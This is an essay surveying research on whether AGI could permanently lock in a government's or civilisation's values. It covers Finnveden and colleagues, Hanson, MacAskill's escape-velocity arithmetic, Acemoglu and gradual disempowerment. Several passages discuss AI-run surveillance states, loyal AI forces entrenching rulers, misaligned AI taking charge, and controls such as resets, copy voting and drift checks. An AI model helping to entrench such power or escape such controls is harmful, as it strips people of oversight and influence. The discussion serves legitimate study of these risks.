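An AI system that starts with a perfect copy of a goal may still drift from it, because acting in the world requires learning, and learning may change the system's goals. An AGI's values may be mixed up with its habits and intuitions, as human values are, rather than stored in a separate file that could be protected. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose an institution that would correct the AI systems within it. It could frequently reset them to an earlier, well-tested state and start a fresh copy of the original for any high-stakes decision. Systems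 that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot, and many copies with slightly different experiences could vote.

Voting works well against random errors. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of misjudging a question, independently of the others. A majority of five copies will then be wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of 21 about once in 740,000 questions. But if one question in a thousand involves an argument that misleads every copy in the same way, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many copies vote.

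Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI, raised a problem of this kind in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*. He imagined a civilisation devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all the systems share, and the civilisation starts producing something other than pleasure. Its official goal has not changed, and error correction would not detect the mistake.

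Finnveden broadly agreed. He thought a civilisation that cared about being correct would probably avoid such mistakes by having many people and AI systems review each argument under different conditions. A civilisation that cared only about stability could forbid all its systems from doing anything resembling philosophy, though he called this a bad idea. Dai replied that if the only way to lock in a value wastes 99% of what the universe could offer, knowing this is more important than knowing that lock-in is possible.

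### Replacing the staff and watching everyone else

Every past government has depended on people who could refuse to work for it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would end this dependence. Loyal AI systems could command the army, produce energy and run the administration, so a strike or a mutiny would no longer threaten the regime. This would also remove the secret sceptics inside the party who worried Caplan, because the regime would not need a party. It would only have to watch people outside the government, which surveillance is better suited to do.

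An extreme version would assign one AI system to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be under 1% of output. Computing prices had historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so the plan was unaffordable in 2022 but might soon become affordable.

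Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. It might only have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. Their main uncertainty is about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised, while a world with many governments might contain it.

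### Four past sources of instability

Finnveden and colleagues name four things that have ended or changed states in the past and explain why each might stop doing so. They say the list is incomplete, and use it to show that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious cause of institutional decay. The Aztec empire lasted for about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm. A world government would have no foreigners to fear. Nobody had the technology to run one until recently, so the lack of one so far may be little evidence about whether one is possible. But AI would not remove this cause by itself. Countries would first have to agree to unite, or one would have to conquer the others, and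 unification might replace foreign wars with civil ones.

Ageing and death change an institution by replacing its leaders and, in a democracy, its voters. Medicine might stop people from ageing, and AI systems would not age. Sandberg's estimate suggests that longer lives alone would do little to prolong the average dictator's rule. AI staff could make a larger difference, because they would remove the need to recruit and train a new generation of officials who might hold different views.

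Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such shifts to stop once people have invented every major technology, or earlier if one power is so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals catch up. But new technology could still change what people want, even if one power were that far ahead. In a footnote, they concede that an institution committed to both keeping power and obeying its population might have to choose between them.

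The last cause is internal rebellion. Soldiers and police officers start many coups, and allow others to succeed by standing aside. Automated forces that shared the institution's goal would do neither, and a popular uprising would have little chance against them. This argument leaves out the danger Svolik found in older democracies, that a leader will dismantle an institution from above. AI systems could increase that danger if they were loyal to whoever held office, and would reduce it only if they were loyal to the rules and could recognise when a leader was breaking them.

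The list also omits institutions that undermine themselves, as Genoa's did. An institution run by AI could do this by making its population so rich or so idle that the original rules no longer suited anyone. Stable AI systems might notice the problem sooner than the Genoese did, but they would still need a solution that their goal allowed.

### How large the claim is

Arbesman's ancient empires lasted 220 years on average, which implies a constant hazard of about 0.45% a year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a constant hazard h for which

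exp(−1,000,000h) = 1/2

so h is ln 2 divided by a million, or about 0.00007% a year. That is about 6,600 times lower than the empires' rate. If 10,000 empires existed at once and each had the historical hazard, about 45 would end every year. At the lower rate, one would end every 144 years or so.

Removing most of the causes of collapse would not be nearly enough for lock-in. If the four sources of instability each contributed a quarter of the hazard, eliminating three would raise the mean life only from 220 years to 880. The table shows how much of the total hazard would have to be removed.

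| Share of the hazard removed | Mean life | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 years | Practically zero |
| 99% | 22,000 years | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 220,000 years | 1% |
| 99.985% | About 1.5 million years | About 50% |
| 99.99% | 2.2 million years | 63% |

Over a million years, even very rare events matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. If that risk stayed constant, it would by itself reduce the chance of lasting a million years to 37%. They argue that an AI civilisation would be much hardier than a human one. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust and killing plants, which machines running on nuclear power would not need.

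The hazard does not have to be constant, and an institution could become more stable in stages. But for an even chance of lasting the whole million years, its yearly hazards must add up to no more than about 0.69. An institution that stayed at the empires' rate would reach that total in 152 years, so it would have to become more stable before then.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the parts of their argument on storing information and preventing outside disruption solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep to their goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by giving up all growth and progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society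 could remain stable for a trillion years, and they put at least a 20% probability on it.

Experience could not confirm that an institution's annual risk of failure is as low as the argument requires. Even a thousand years without failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 0.3%. Testers could gather evidence about digital systems much faster by putting thousands of copies through simulated crises. But they can simulate only the crises they think of, and an institution that had survived all of those would be most at risk from the ones they missed.

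### Can the original settle a new question?

Even if error correction had kept the American minimum wage at $3.35 an hour forever, inflation would still have reduced its value. To prevent this kind of drift, somebody has to know what a rule is for and adjust it. Finnveden and colleagues would give this job to a stored mind. Whenever an unclear case came up, the institution would start the mind from its original state, tell it the facts and ask for a ruling. Mahoney and Thelen thought the gap between a rule and its use was permanent because circumstances and interpreters both change. A stored mind would keep the interpreter the same, though circumstances would still change.

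The judge would still have to learn enough to understand the question, and that might change its views. Suppose its founders told it to keep government democratic, and centuries later people can copy their own minds. To decide whether someone who makes a thousand copies gets a thousand votes, the judge has to learn what the copies are, how they live and who would gain from each answer, and somebody must select and order those facts.

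Finnveden and colleagues list three signs that a judge has drifted. Its ruling may contradict something the original clearly stated. A less informed copy, given a fair summary, may be confident that the better informed one has broken a rule. Or the ruling may depend on the order in which the judge heard the arguments. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore brief many copies in different ways, let them debate, and compare the results.

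These checks would expose disagreement, but they could not supply an answer missing from the original goal. If half the copies favoured one vote per person and half one vote per copy, the founders' idea of democracy may not have covered the case. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could then pick an option that was clearly not disastrous and keep its systems away from the question in future. In the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological progress so that new questions stopped arising.

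An institution that picks a safe option is still interpreting the rule. After several thousand such interpretations, each harmless, it might be doing something its founders would not recognise. It could avoid this by stagnating, which would mean giving up a great deal, or by having a goal that leaves little to interpret. A ban on one kind of weapon would probably be much easier to preserve for a million years than democracy. The claim that AGI could preserve "highly nuanced" values is therefore the less convincing part of the argument, even though such values would be easy to store.

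### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the idea of lock-in in August 2022, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. *AGI and Lock-in*, published two months later, mentions Hanson's review without replying to it directly, but much of the paper is relevant to his objections.

Hanson first argued that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it "consistently rots". He also doubted that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning could not affect them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AGI might not do this, and rely on resets, tests and supervision instead. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with firms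 and nations, which cannot restore their staff to an earlier state. It is a weaker answer to the comparison with software, which usually rots because the systems around it change while the code stays the same, a problem that resetting the code would not fix.

Hanson also doubted that any power would take over the world. He thought permanent control was remotely possible only if a single AI rapidly improved itself until it outclassed everyone else, and he considered that unlikely. Caplan had made a similar point in 2008, arguing that modern communications would stop the first country to make an AI breakthrough from keeping it to itself long enough to dominate the others.

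*AGI and Lock-in* argues that most of the world's powers could set up the institution by agreement, so a sudden takeover would not be necessary. Rivals often fail to make such bargains because neither can trust the other to keep its word. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, and then give those systems the military strength to enforce it. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the design, so the agreement would depend on people being able to inspect the systems' goals reliably.

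Without a dominant power, established by conquest or agreement, foreign intervention would remain a danger and competition could still reward some values over others. Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilise anyway if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer died of old age, and AI systems could serve any goal equally well. They do not try to show that this would happen, and their claim about stability over millions of years assumes a dominant power.

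Hanson argued that "forever" is the wrong word because even a power that ruled the Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt a very long lock-in, but a billion years would easily satisfy their definition. Hanson's more practical worry was that MacAskill's remedy might cause the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. MacAskill wanted institutions strong enough to restrain competition while humanity reflected on its values.

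### If alignment fails

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, the philosopher Michael Plant noticed a tension between the fear that people will use aligned AI to lock in their values and the fear that nobody will manage to align AI. Finnveden replied that most pessimists about alignment think it is possible in principle but expect people to run out of time before they solve it.

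Finnveden and colleagues also argue that an institution seeking stability would face an easier version of the alignment problem. Its AI systems would only need to be about as capable as humans, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban competing systems. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment. They do not discuss whether a world under such AI would be stable.

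In a case between these two, AI systems might be reliable enough for people to hand them most work, but still go wrong far too often for an institution meant to last a million years. Such a world could be rich and orderly without being locked in.

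## 2025: how temporary power might become lasting

*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that already has capable AI, loyal forces and hardly any rivals. A government that wanted to build one would first have to stay in power long enough to do so. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this earlier stage in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid progress in AI.

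### Do the effects of present actions fade?

MacAskill was answering people who think that the effects of present actions "wash out", meaning that after a certain date they make little or no predictable difference to how good things are. A new pension law may help people for decades, but nobody can say whether it will make the year 12,000 better or worse. People who hold this view often make an exception for human extinction, because it would be permanent, and conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should concentrate on preventing it.

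MacAskill doubts that extinction is a clear exception. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of space at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace humanity. Someone who expected the replacements to do as well as humans should therefore value preventing extinction at about a quarter of what they otherwise would. To value it more highly, they would have to judge that humans would run the distant future better, a kind of judgement they had called impossible.

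He uses the term persistent path dependence for effects that meet three conditions:

- They could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
- They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that this is long.
- They change the expected value of civilisation, even in the very distant future.

The first condition is close to what political scientists call contingency, and the second is a much stricter version of their idea of a lasting legacy. Neither requires increasing returns, so they describe path dependence in the broad sense, not in Pierson's narrower sense. The third has no counterpart in the older work, since Collier and Collier could explain Brazil's party system without judging whether it was good.

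The third condition is the hardest to meet. An end to ageing would probably affect the future for a very long time, but it might either entrench old prejudices or give people longer to learn from their mistakes. MacAskill is more convincing about a world dictatorship. He argues that the people most likely to win such power are more prone to sadism and narcissism than average, and that a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees.

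### How much could one century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He bases this estimate on judgement rather than a model.

An invented example shows roughly how large a change he means. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is then 2,500. It would fall by about a third if events up to 2100 led a well-informed observer at that point to put the chance of the good future at either 79% or 21%. That would be a large effect for one century, but the less likely outcome would still have about a one in five chance.

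The estimate depends heavily on when AGI arrives. MacAskill cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition, and 90% by 2100. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at over one in three. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement.

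### Designed successors and chosen beliefs

Earlier writers had discussed institutions run by AGI and leaders who do not age. MacAskill adds that people may be able to choose the values of their successors. The German survey that Voth cites found only a weak resemblance between parents and children, which suggests that past generations could do this only very imperfectly. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to do the same for their children. If the correlation between each generation and the next were 0.999, the correlation between the first generation and one a thousand generations later would still be 0.37.

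A dictator with this technology could fill the country with citizens who sincerely supported him, so he would not need to watch the population. Designed successors could also lock in a society's values without a dictator. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents could end it by giving every child the accepted morality of the day.

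People might also be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A believer could choose to become so certain of a religion that no later evidence would change their mind. Some preferences would last because the people who had them would want to keep them. For example, someone who wants to obey a particular teacher, and to go on wanting this, has no reason to undo the change. MacAskill thinks the practice might spread beyond zealots, because communities could pressure their members to make themselves unable to hold views that others find repugnant.

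Early edits could matter even if nobody meant them to be final. Suppose someone ranks liberty above equality, equality above tradition, and tradition above liberty. To be consistent, they have to give up one of these rankings. If they drop the third, liberty ends up at the top and tradition at the bottom. If they drop the first, equality ends up at the top and liberty at the bottom. Forethought's full edition of the essay notes that such choices may be very sensitive to the circumstances in which people make them.

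### Technological maturity and the defender's advantage

MacAskill also expects fewer outside events to upset the plans of people in power. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he thinks inventions will stop disrupting societies at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. He adds that disruption would slow well before then, as fewer inventions remained, and that AI would help leaders foresee droughts, epidemics and the results of their own mistakes. But new inventions and poor foresight are only some of the causes of change. Christianity, for example, spread through the Roman Empire without any great invention. Good forecasts also help a leader less when rivals have them too.

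Rivals would matter less under defence-dominance, a situation in which holding territory takes much less effort and fewer resources than conquering it. Nuclear weapons, though purely destructive, favour the defender because even a much stronger country does not want to suffer a nuclear attack. Past defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, were temporary, but MacAskill thinks that defenders might keep their advantage indefinitely in conflicts between star systems.

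In a Forethought footnote, MacAskill says that war between star systems would more likely than not favour the defender, though he is not confident of it. He argues that an attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, probably in full view. It would know only where its targets had been years earlier, and the defender could keep moving them. The defender could also surround its star system with dust, since a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light would cause a nuclear explosion on hitting a grain. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

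If he is right, whoever first acquires a star system could keep it, so the rule for allocating them would matter a great deal. Giving each system to the first arrival would favour the most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. The choice could come soon after an intelligence explosion, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

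What happens inside permanent borders could still change. According to the same footnotes, ideas could spread without any change in ownership. Distance could also weaken the founders' control, since a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A distant colony would keep its founders' values only if the AI running it preserved them locally, so this part of the argument still depends on AI systems' goals remaining stable.

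### Lock-in escape velocity

A government does not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine extends people's life expectancy faster than they age, so that each treatment keeps them alive until a better one arrives.

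Whether power lasts depends on the risk of losing it in each period. The table compares a constant 5% risk with one that starts at 5% and halves each period.

| Period | Length in years | Total years | Survival with a 5% risk every time | Survival if the risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 93% |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 86% | 91% |
| 5 | 160 | 310 | 77% | 91% |
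| 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 14 | 81,920 | 163,830 | 49% | 90% |

With a steady 5% risk, the chance of surviving n periods is 0.95 to the power n, which eventually approaches zero. If the risk halves, the chance is

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × …

and this never falls below about 90%, however many periods follow.

Because the periods keep getting longer, a steady 5% risk per period means a falling risk per year. The yearly risk is about 0.5% in the first period, which lasts ten years, and about 0.00006% in the fourteenth, which lasts 81,920 years. That is a fall by a factor of more than 8,000. If the yearly risk had stayed at 0.5%, the chance of lasting 163,830 years would be practically zero.

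Forethought gives the general condition in another footnote. If h(s) is the hazard at time s, then

survival to time t = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its total hazard over all future time is finite, which requires the hazard to fall faster than 1/t. In the steady case, the hazard halves each time the regime's age roughly doubles, so it falls only as fast as 1/t and the regime almost certainly ends eventually. If the risk per period also halves, the yearly hazard falls by three quarters each time, which is fast enough.

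Most of the argument does not require the regime to last forever. Even in the steady case, it would have a 42% chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, and a 15% chance of lasting over a trillion years. But a single risk that did not fall would undermine the result. If natural disasters posed the constant risk that Ord estimated, the chance of surviving a million years would fall from 90% to 33% in the more favourable case.

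The arithmetic does not show that rulers can make their hazard fall in this way. They have always had reason to use one secure period to prepare for the next, and Pierson described how groups use political authority to gain more of it. MacAskill lists many rulers who tried to suppress their opponents permanently, but such attempts can fail. In his English example, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The risk to Scheffer's premodern states rose at first as they aged. Greater power can also make a government more worth seizing, as wealth did in Genoa.

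Escape velocity therefore depends on new tools arriving before the current period of power ends. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, illustrates this with a hypothetical dictator who holds power for ten years, uses that time to gain 20 more, and reaches AGI within those 20. Without AGI or something like it, he would be in much the same position as earlier dictators.

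MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely, and that passing it may already be possible. He suggests that even the American founders might turn out to have passed it. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years in recognisable form, and would last far longer if the United States led in AI and built those values into institutions run by AGI. Calling that effect predictable would be odd, though, since nobody in 1787 could have foreseen the technology it would depend on.

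Rockets are a more immediate example of a lead that might last. In a November 2026 podcast listed in Forethought's *ForeWord*, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They asked whether the country could then "pull up the ladder" by keeping rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to keep rivals out but hold back from using it. A lead in launching is not yet defence-dominance, because launch sites on Earth are within reach of other countries' missiles.

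### Is lock-in only a matter of degree?

MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence, with "no bright line" between it and the ordinary kind. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he does not want to define it as a state that nobody could leave. He also does not want to define it as any state that is likely to last, because a loose description of the state would cover a free and happy society that stayed that way for thousands of years, and a strict one would exclude a society that could never escape a cycle of boom and bust. He thinks some past events have had effects that persist today, such as early inventions, which made every later generation richer.

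Yet he also argues that the key drivers of social change are "set to end". If lock-in is only strong path dependence, AI may differ from earlier causes of institutional change only in degree. But if those drivers do end, a limit on every earlier institution will have disappeared.

The two positions can be reconciled. A yearly hazard could fall from 3% to 0.3%, and eventually to 0.00003%, without crossing any sharp boundary. Expected life would rise from 33 years to over three million. MacAskill's earlier comparison of society to molten glass, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, fits this reading well because glass stiffens gradually as it cools. But defining lock-in as a matter of degree does not show that the hazard will fall that far. The Crooked Timber post calls it contentious even to say that history has tended to move from early flexibility to later rigidity.

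MacAskill also compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The ball settles because friction slows it and nobody spins the wheel again. History would settle in the same way only if new people, ideas and conflicts stopped disturbing society. Whether they will is disputed, so the comparison illustrates his conclusion but doesn't support it.

In a 2026 Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi defined lock-in more sharply, as civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or coming close enough for the state to draw it in. They consider this at least as likely as extinction this century. This is closer to the kind of definition MacAskill had found unsatisfactory the year before, but it is clearer, because a society that later left the state would be strong evidence against a claim of lock-in. In *Here Are The Pathways*,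 the founder of the group Formation Research accepts that "persistent path dependence" may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it gets the point across.

### Could self-modification make the world less stable?

Tools for choosing values could also increase the rate of change. Some people would use them to explore new ways of living, and small changes in each generation could eventually leave descendants with little in common with their ancestors. People who fixed their beliefs might also lose to rivals who could still learn. A reader of Forethought's summary similarly asked whether immortal beings with conflicting values would be subject to natural selection.

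One reply is that an actor can keep its aims fixed while changing its methods. A church that could never doubt its creed might still adopt better weapons and accounting. Another reply is that people may fix their values and never reverse the decision. If 1% of those who were still flexible did this each century, fewer than 1% of people would be flexible after 500 centuries.

This second reply assumes that rigidity is no disadvantage. Suppose instead that each century the owners of 1% of flexible people's resources fix their values and become rigid, while rigid people lose 2% of their resources to more adaptable rivals. The rigid share of resources then settles at one third, where the two flows are equal. Self-modification would stabilise the world only if people with fixed values could keep their resources, perhaps because they had no serious rivals or because defence was easy.

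Competition could also produce stable values that depended little on this century's choices. Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias distinguishes a takeover by one power from a process in which many competitors evolve until the fittest values become the most common. In the second case, the same values might prevail whichever country led in AI, so the result would be persistent but not path dependent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that future people will probably understand such pressures well enough to coordinate against them, and that a dictator without rivals would not face them. Such coordination would have to include every actor strong enough to benefit from breaking it, so the reply is most persuasive if power is already concentrated.

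### Short commitments that can be renewed

How long an action's effects last can change whether people should take it. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons this century from 1% to zero, but whose authoritarian controls would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the full value of the future is 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government is the worse choice only because the loss persists. If value is spread evenly over time, the loss would have to last for more than a fifth of the future to outweigh the reduction in risk. Someone who expected the loss to fade within a few centuries should therefore support the government.

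They suggest making major international laws expire unless governments renew them, and postponing claims to resources in space. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) had already proposed gaining time for thought through the logic of escape velocity, in which each short step gains time to prepare the next. The leading country might pause its most advanced AI work for a month, which is easier to agree on than a pause of decades, and extend the pause if necessary. Similarly, a world convention could spend a month writing a constitution that lasted only a year.

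Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that the two cases differ. A ruler wants power throughout and can use each success to achieve the next, but people who agree to a short pause may change their minds during it and not want a longer one. If each extension had an 80% chance of approval, the chance of five in a row would be 33%. Watts added that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. Another commenter, OscarD, worried that people who want faster AI development would oppose even a month's pause if its supporters said openly that it might be extended.

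In April 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited members of an online forum to discuss the whole series of essays. Participants disagreed about when to pause. Some preferred to wait about two years, because more capable AI could then do much more of the thinking, and because they feared that an early pause that produced no results would make a second one less likely. Others replied that an early pause would set a precedent and allow time to make AI systems better at philosophy before they became good at persuading people of bad arguments. Waiting makes more sense if governments will agree to only one short pause than if a first pause would make it easier to get another.

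## 2025 to 2026: AI compared with earlier critical junctures

People who disagree about when to pause AI mostly agree that the coming years will matter more than usual. Some economists think so too, but don't expect the results to last for a million years. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) calls the present a critical juncture, along with European colonialism and the spread of industrial technology. He argues that in all three periods, new circumstances disrupted societies, and even small institutional differences between them shaped how they responded.

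### A shock that magnifies differences

Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the term this sense in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *critical juncture*, they describe "a major event or confluence of factors" that disrupts a society's economic or political balance. Such an event can weaken institutions that extract wealth for an elite, or make them harsher. Acemoglu and Robinson ask what a shock did to existing differences, which brings them closest to Slater and Simmons's idea of critical antecedents. Capoccia and Kelemen would ask who could have chosen otherwise, and Collier and Munck would ask what changed and lasted.

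Their main example is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50% of Europe's people in the 1300s. Labour became scarce and wages rose. Lords in eastern Europe were strong enough to hold wages down, and serfdom there eventually became harsher. English lords also tried to hold wages down, with a 1351 law that capped them, but failed. In western Europe workers gained bargaining power and serfdom declined.

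An example with invented numbers shows how the same shock can have opposite effects in two regions. Suppose a lord can either pay a labourer the market wage, or pay him 8 and stop him from leaving, which costs another 5 in the east and 9 in the west, where he can easily escape to a town. If the market wage is 10, coercion saves only 2 in wages, so neither lord bothers with it. If the plague raises the wage to 16, coercion saves 8, which makes it worthwhile in the east but not in the west, and the regions diverge. A larger shock that raised the wage to 18 would make coercion worthwhile in both.

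Research on German cities supports much of this account. Dittmar and Bosshart found in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* that eastern and western cities had similar levels of development before the plague. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to both earlier trends and the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west. In slides from 2022, they add that the dividing line followed the River Elbe and that the divergence predicts where lords later adopted coercive rules for farm labour.

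The political differences that existed before the plague were not especially small, though. Many rulers competed for power in the west, while powerful lords dominated the lands east of the Elbe, which German settlers had colonised. The German evidence shows that a shock can make political differences matter economically when they didn't before, but it is weaker support for the idea that tiny differences can send societies in opposite directions.

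Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) consider the plague plausibly exogenous, meaning that Europe's economy did not cause it. That makes the case unusually clear, because it is hard to think of an earlier cause of both the plague and the later divergence. By contrast, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, traces today's leading AI systems largely to American finance, research and business culture. If American and European institutions diverge after AI, those older conditions might explain both the technology and the divergence.

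Acemoglu does not expect a juncture to fix institutions in place. He distinguishes persistence, in which an institution keeps its original form, from path dependence, in which it changes but its starting point influences how. He also thinks people can choose what kind of AI to build, since companies can design it to replace workers or to help them. He thinks the belief that AGI is feasible and desirable partly reflects ideology.

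*From Firms to Computation* (2025) points out that Acemoglu's work on AI mostly treats it as a factor of production, like machinery, rather than as an agent. If AI is only a factor of production, it can shift wealth and power between groups, as the plague did, but people will still run the institutions. The arguments for lock-in from AGI begin by dropping that assumption.

### Why AI might drive countries apart

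*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's idea to present-day governments and gives four reasons to expect institutions to diverge. One is that AI affects many industries in different ways. It may change software engineering a great deal and medicine less, so countries that depend on different industries will adapt differently.

Another reason is that AI develops faster than law, so countries handle new problems with the laws they already have. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright had a specific law behind it. China had issued rules on deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly.

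The article's account of the speed of AI progress relies on a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If lawmaking has not sped up as well, this faster doubling strengthens the article's argument.

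Access to AI is also very unequal. The United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people do not use the internet. Finally, governments disagree about what AI is likely to do. The United Arab Emirates sees it as a way to industrialise and appointed the world's first AI minister. Britain was more worried about serious harm and set up an institute to test AI systems. Nagar and Eaves contrast this with 2020, when nearly all governments accepted that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. But those governments still adopted very different lockdowns, so agreement about the facts may not prevent divergence.

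They expect countries to diverge most if AI advances rapidly and stays concentrated in rich countries. The United States, and probably China, would then build institutions to regulate trade between AI agents, raise revenue from an economy run largely by AI, and deal with the leading companies. Some other countries would still be extending internet access, and India might add AI agents to its public identification and payment systems. If AI advanced slowly and spread widely, governments would have time to copy one another, and the differences would be smaller.

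This forecast assumes that a larger shock produces more divergence. The wage example shows that a larger shock could instead produce less divergence, if the pressure to adopt AI became strong enough to override local differences. Nagar and Eaves explain more fully how differences might arise than how they would last. They come closest to describing a mechanism of reproduction in an example from the Industrial Revolution, when British fire insurers helped corporations expand and corporations gave the insurers business. Institutions that support each other in this way may last, but the article does not identify such a pair for AI.

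### Losing influence without a turning point

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to push countries in the same direction. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these systems need people. Workers have received about 60% of American national output for over a century, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments would have less reason to keep people educated and content, and those that refused to replace people with AI would lose to rivals that replaced them.

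Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, can become more independent of their citizens because they need less tax from them. Norway, an exception, was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that countries with strong democratic institutions might keep them for some time after AI profits replaced taxes on work. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs their labour, so it is only a partial test of what might happen with AI.

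Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct a problem in another can move the problem into the system meant to correct it. If AI took most jobs, for instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The problem would then move from the economy into politics, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this process is drift, since elections and courts would continue while doing less of what people wanted from them. It might include no short period of open choice, and so no critical juncture. Yet Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". Their reason, which resembles one in *AGI and Lock-in*, is that past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people, and AI could remove that reliance. People's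 lack of influence would last, though the institutions themselves might keep changing rapidly.

Jedlička objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose from a new technology usually organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their strike in 2023. He expects some groups to become dependent on the AI industry and others to organise against it, with different results in different countries.

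Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They think AI-assisted police and armies could also prevent a revolt. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early years, when workers still have bargaining power. Resistance would matter later only if it created lasting protections before that power ran out.

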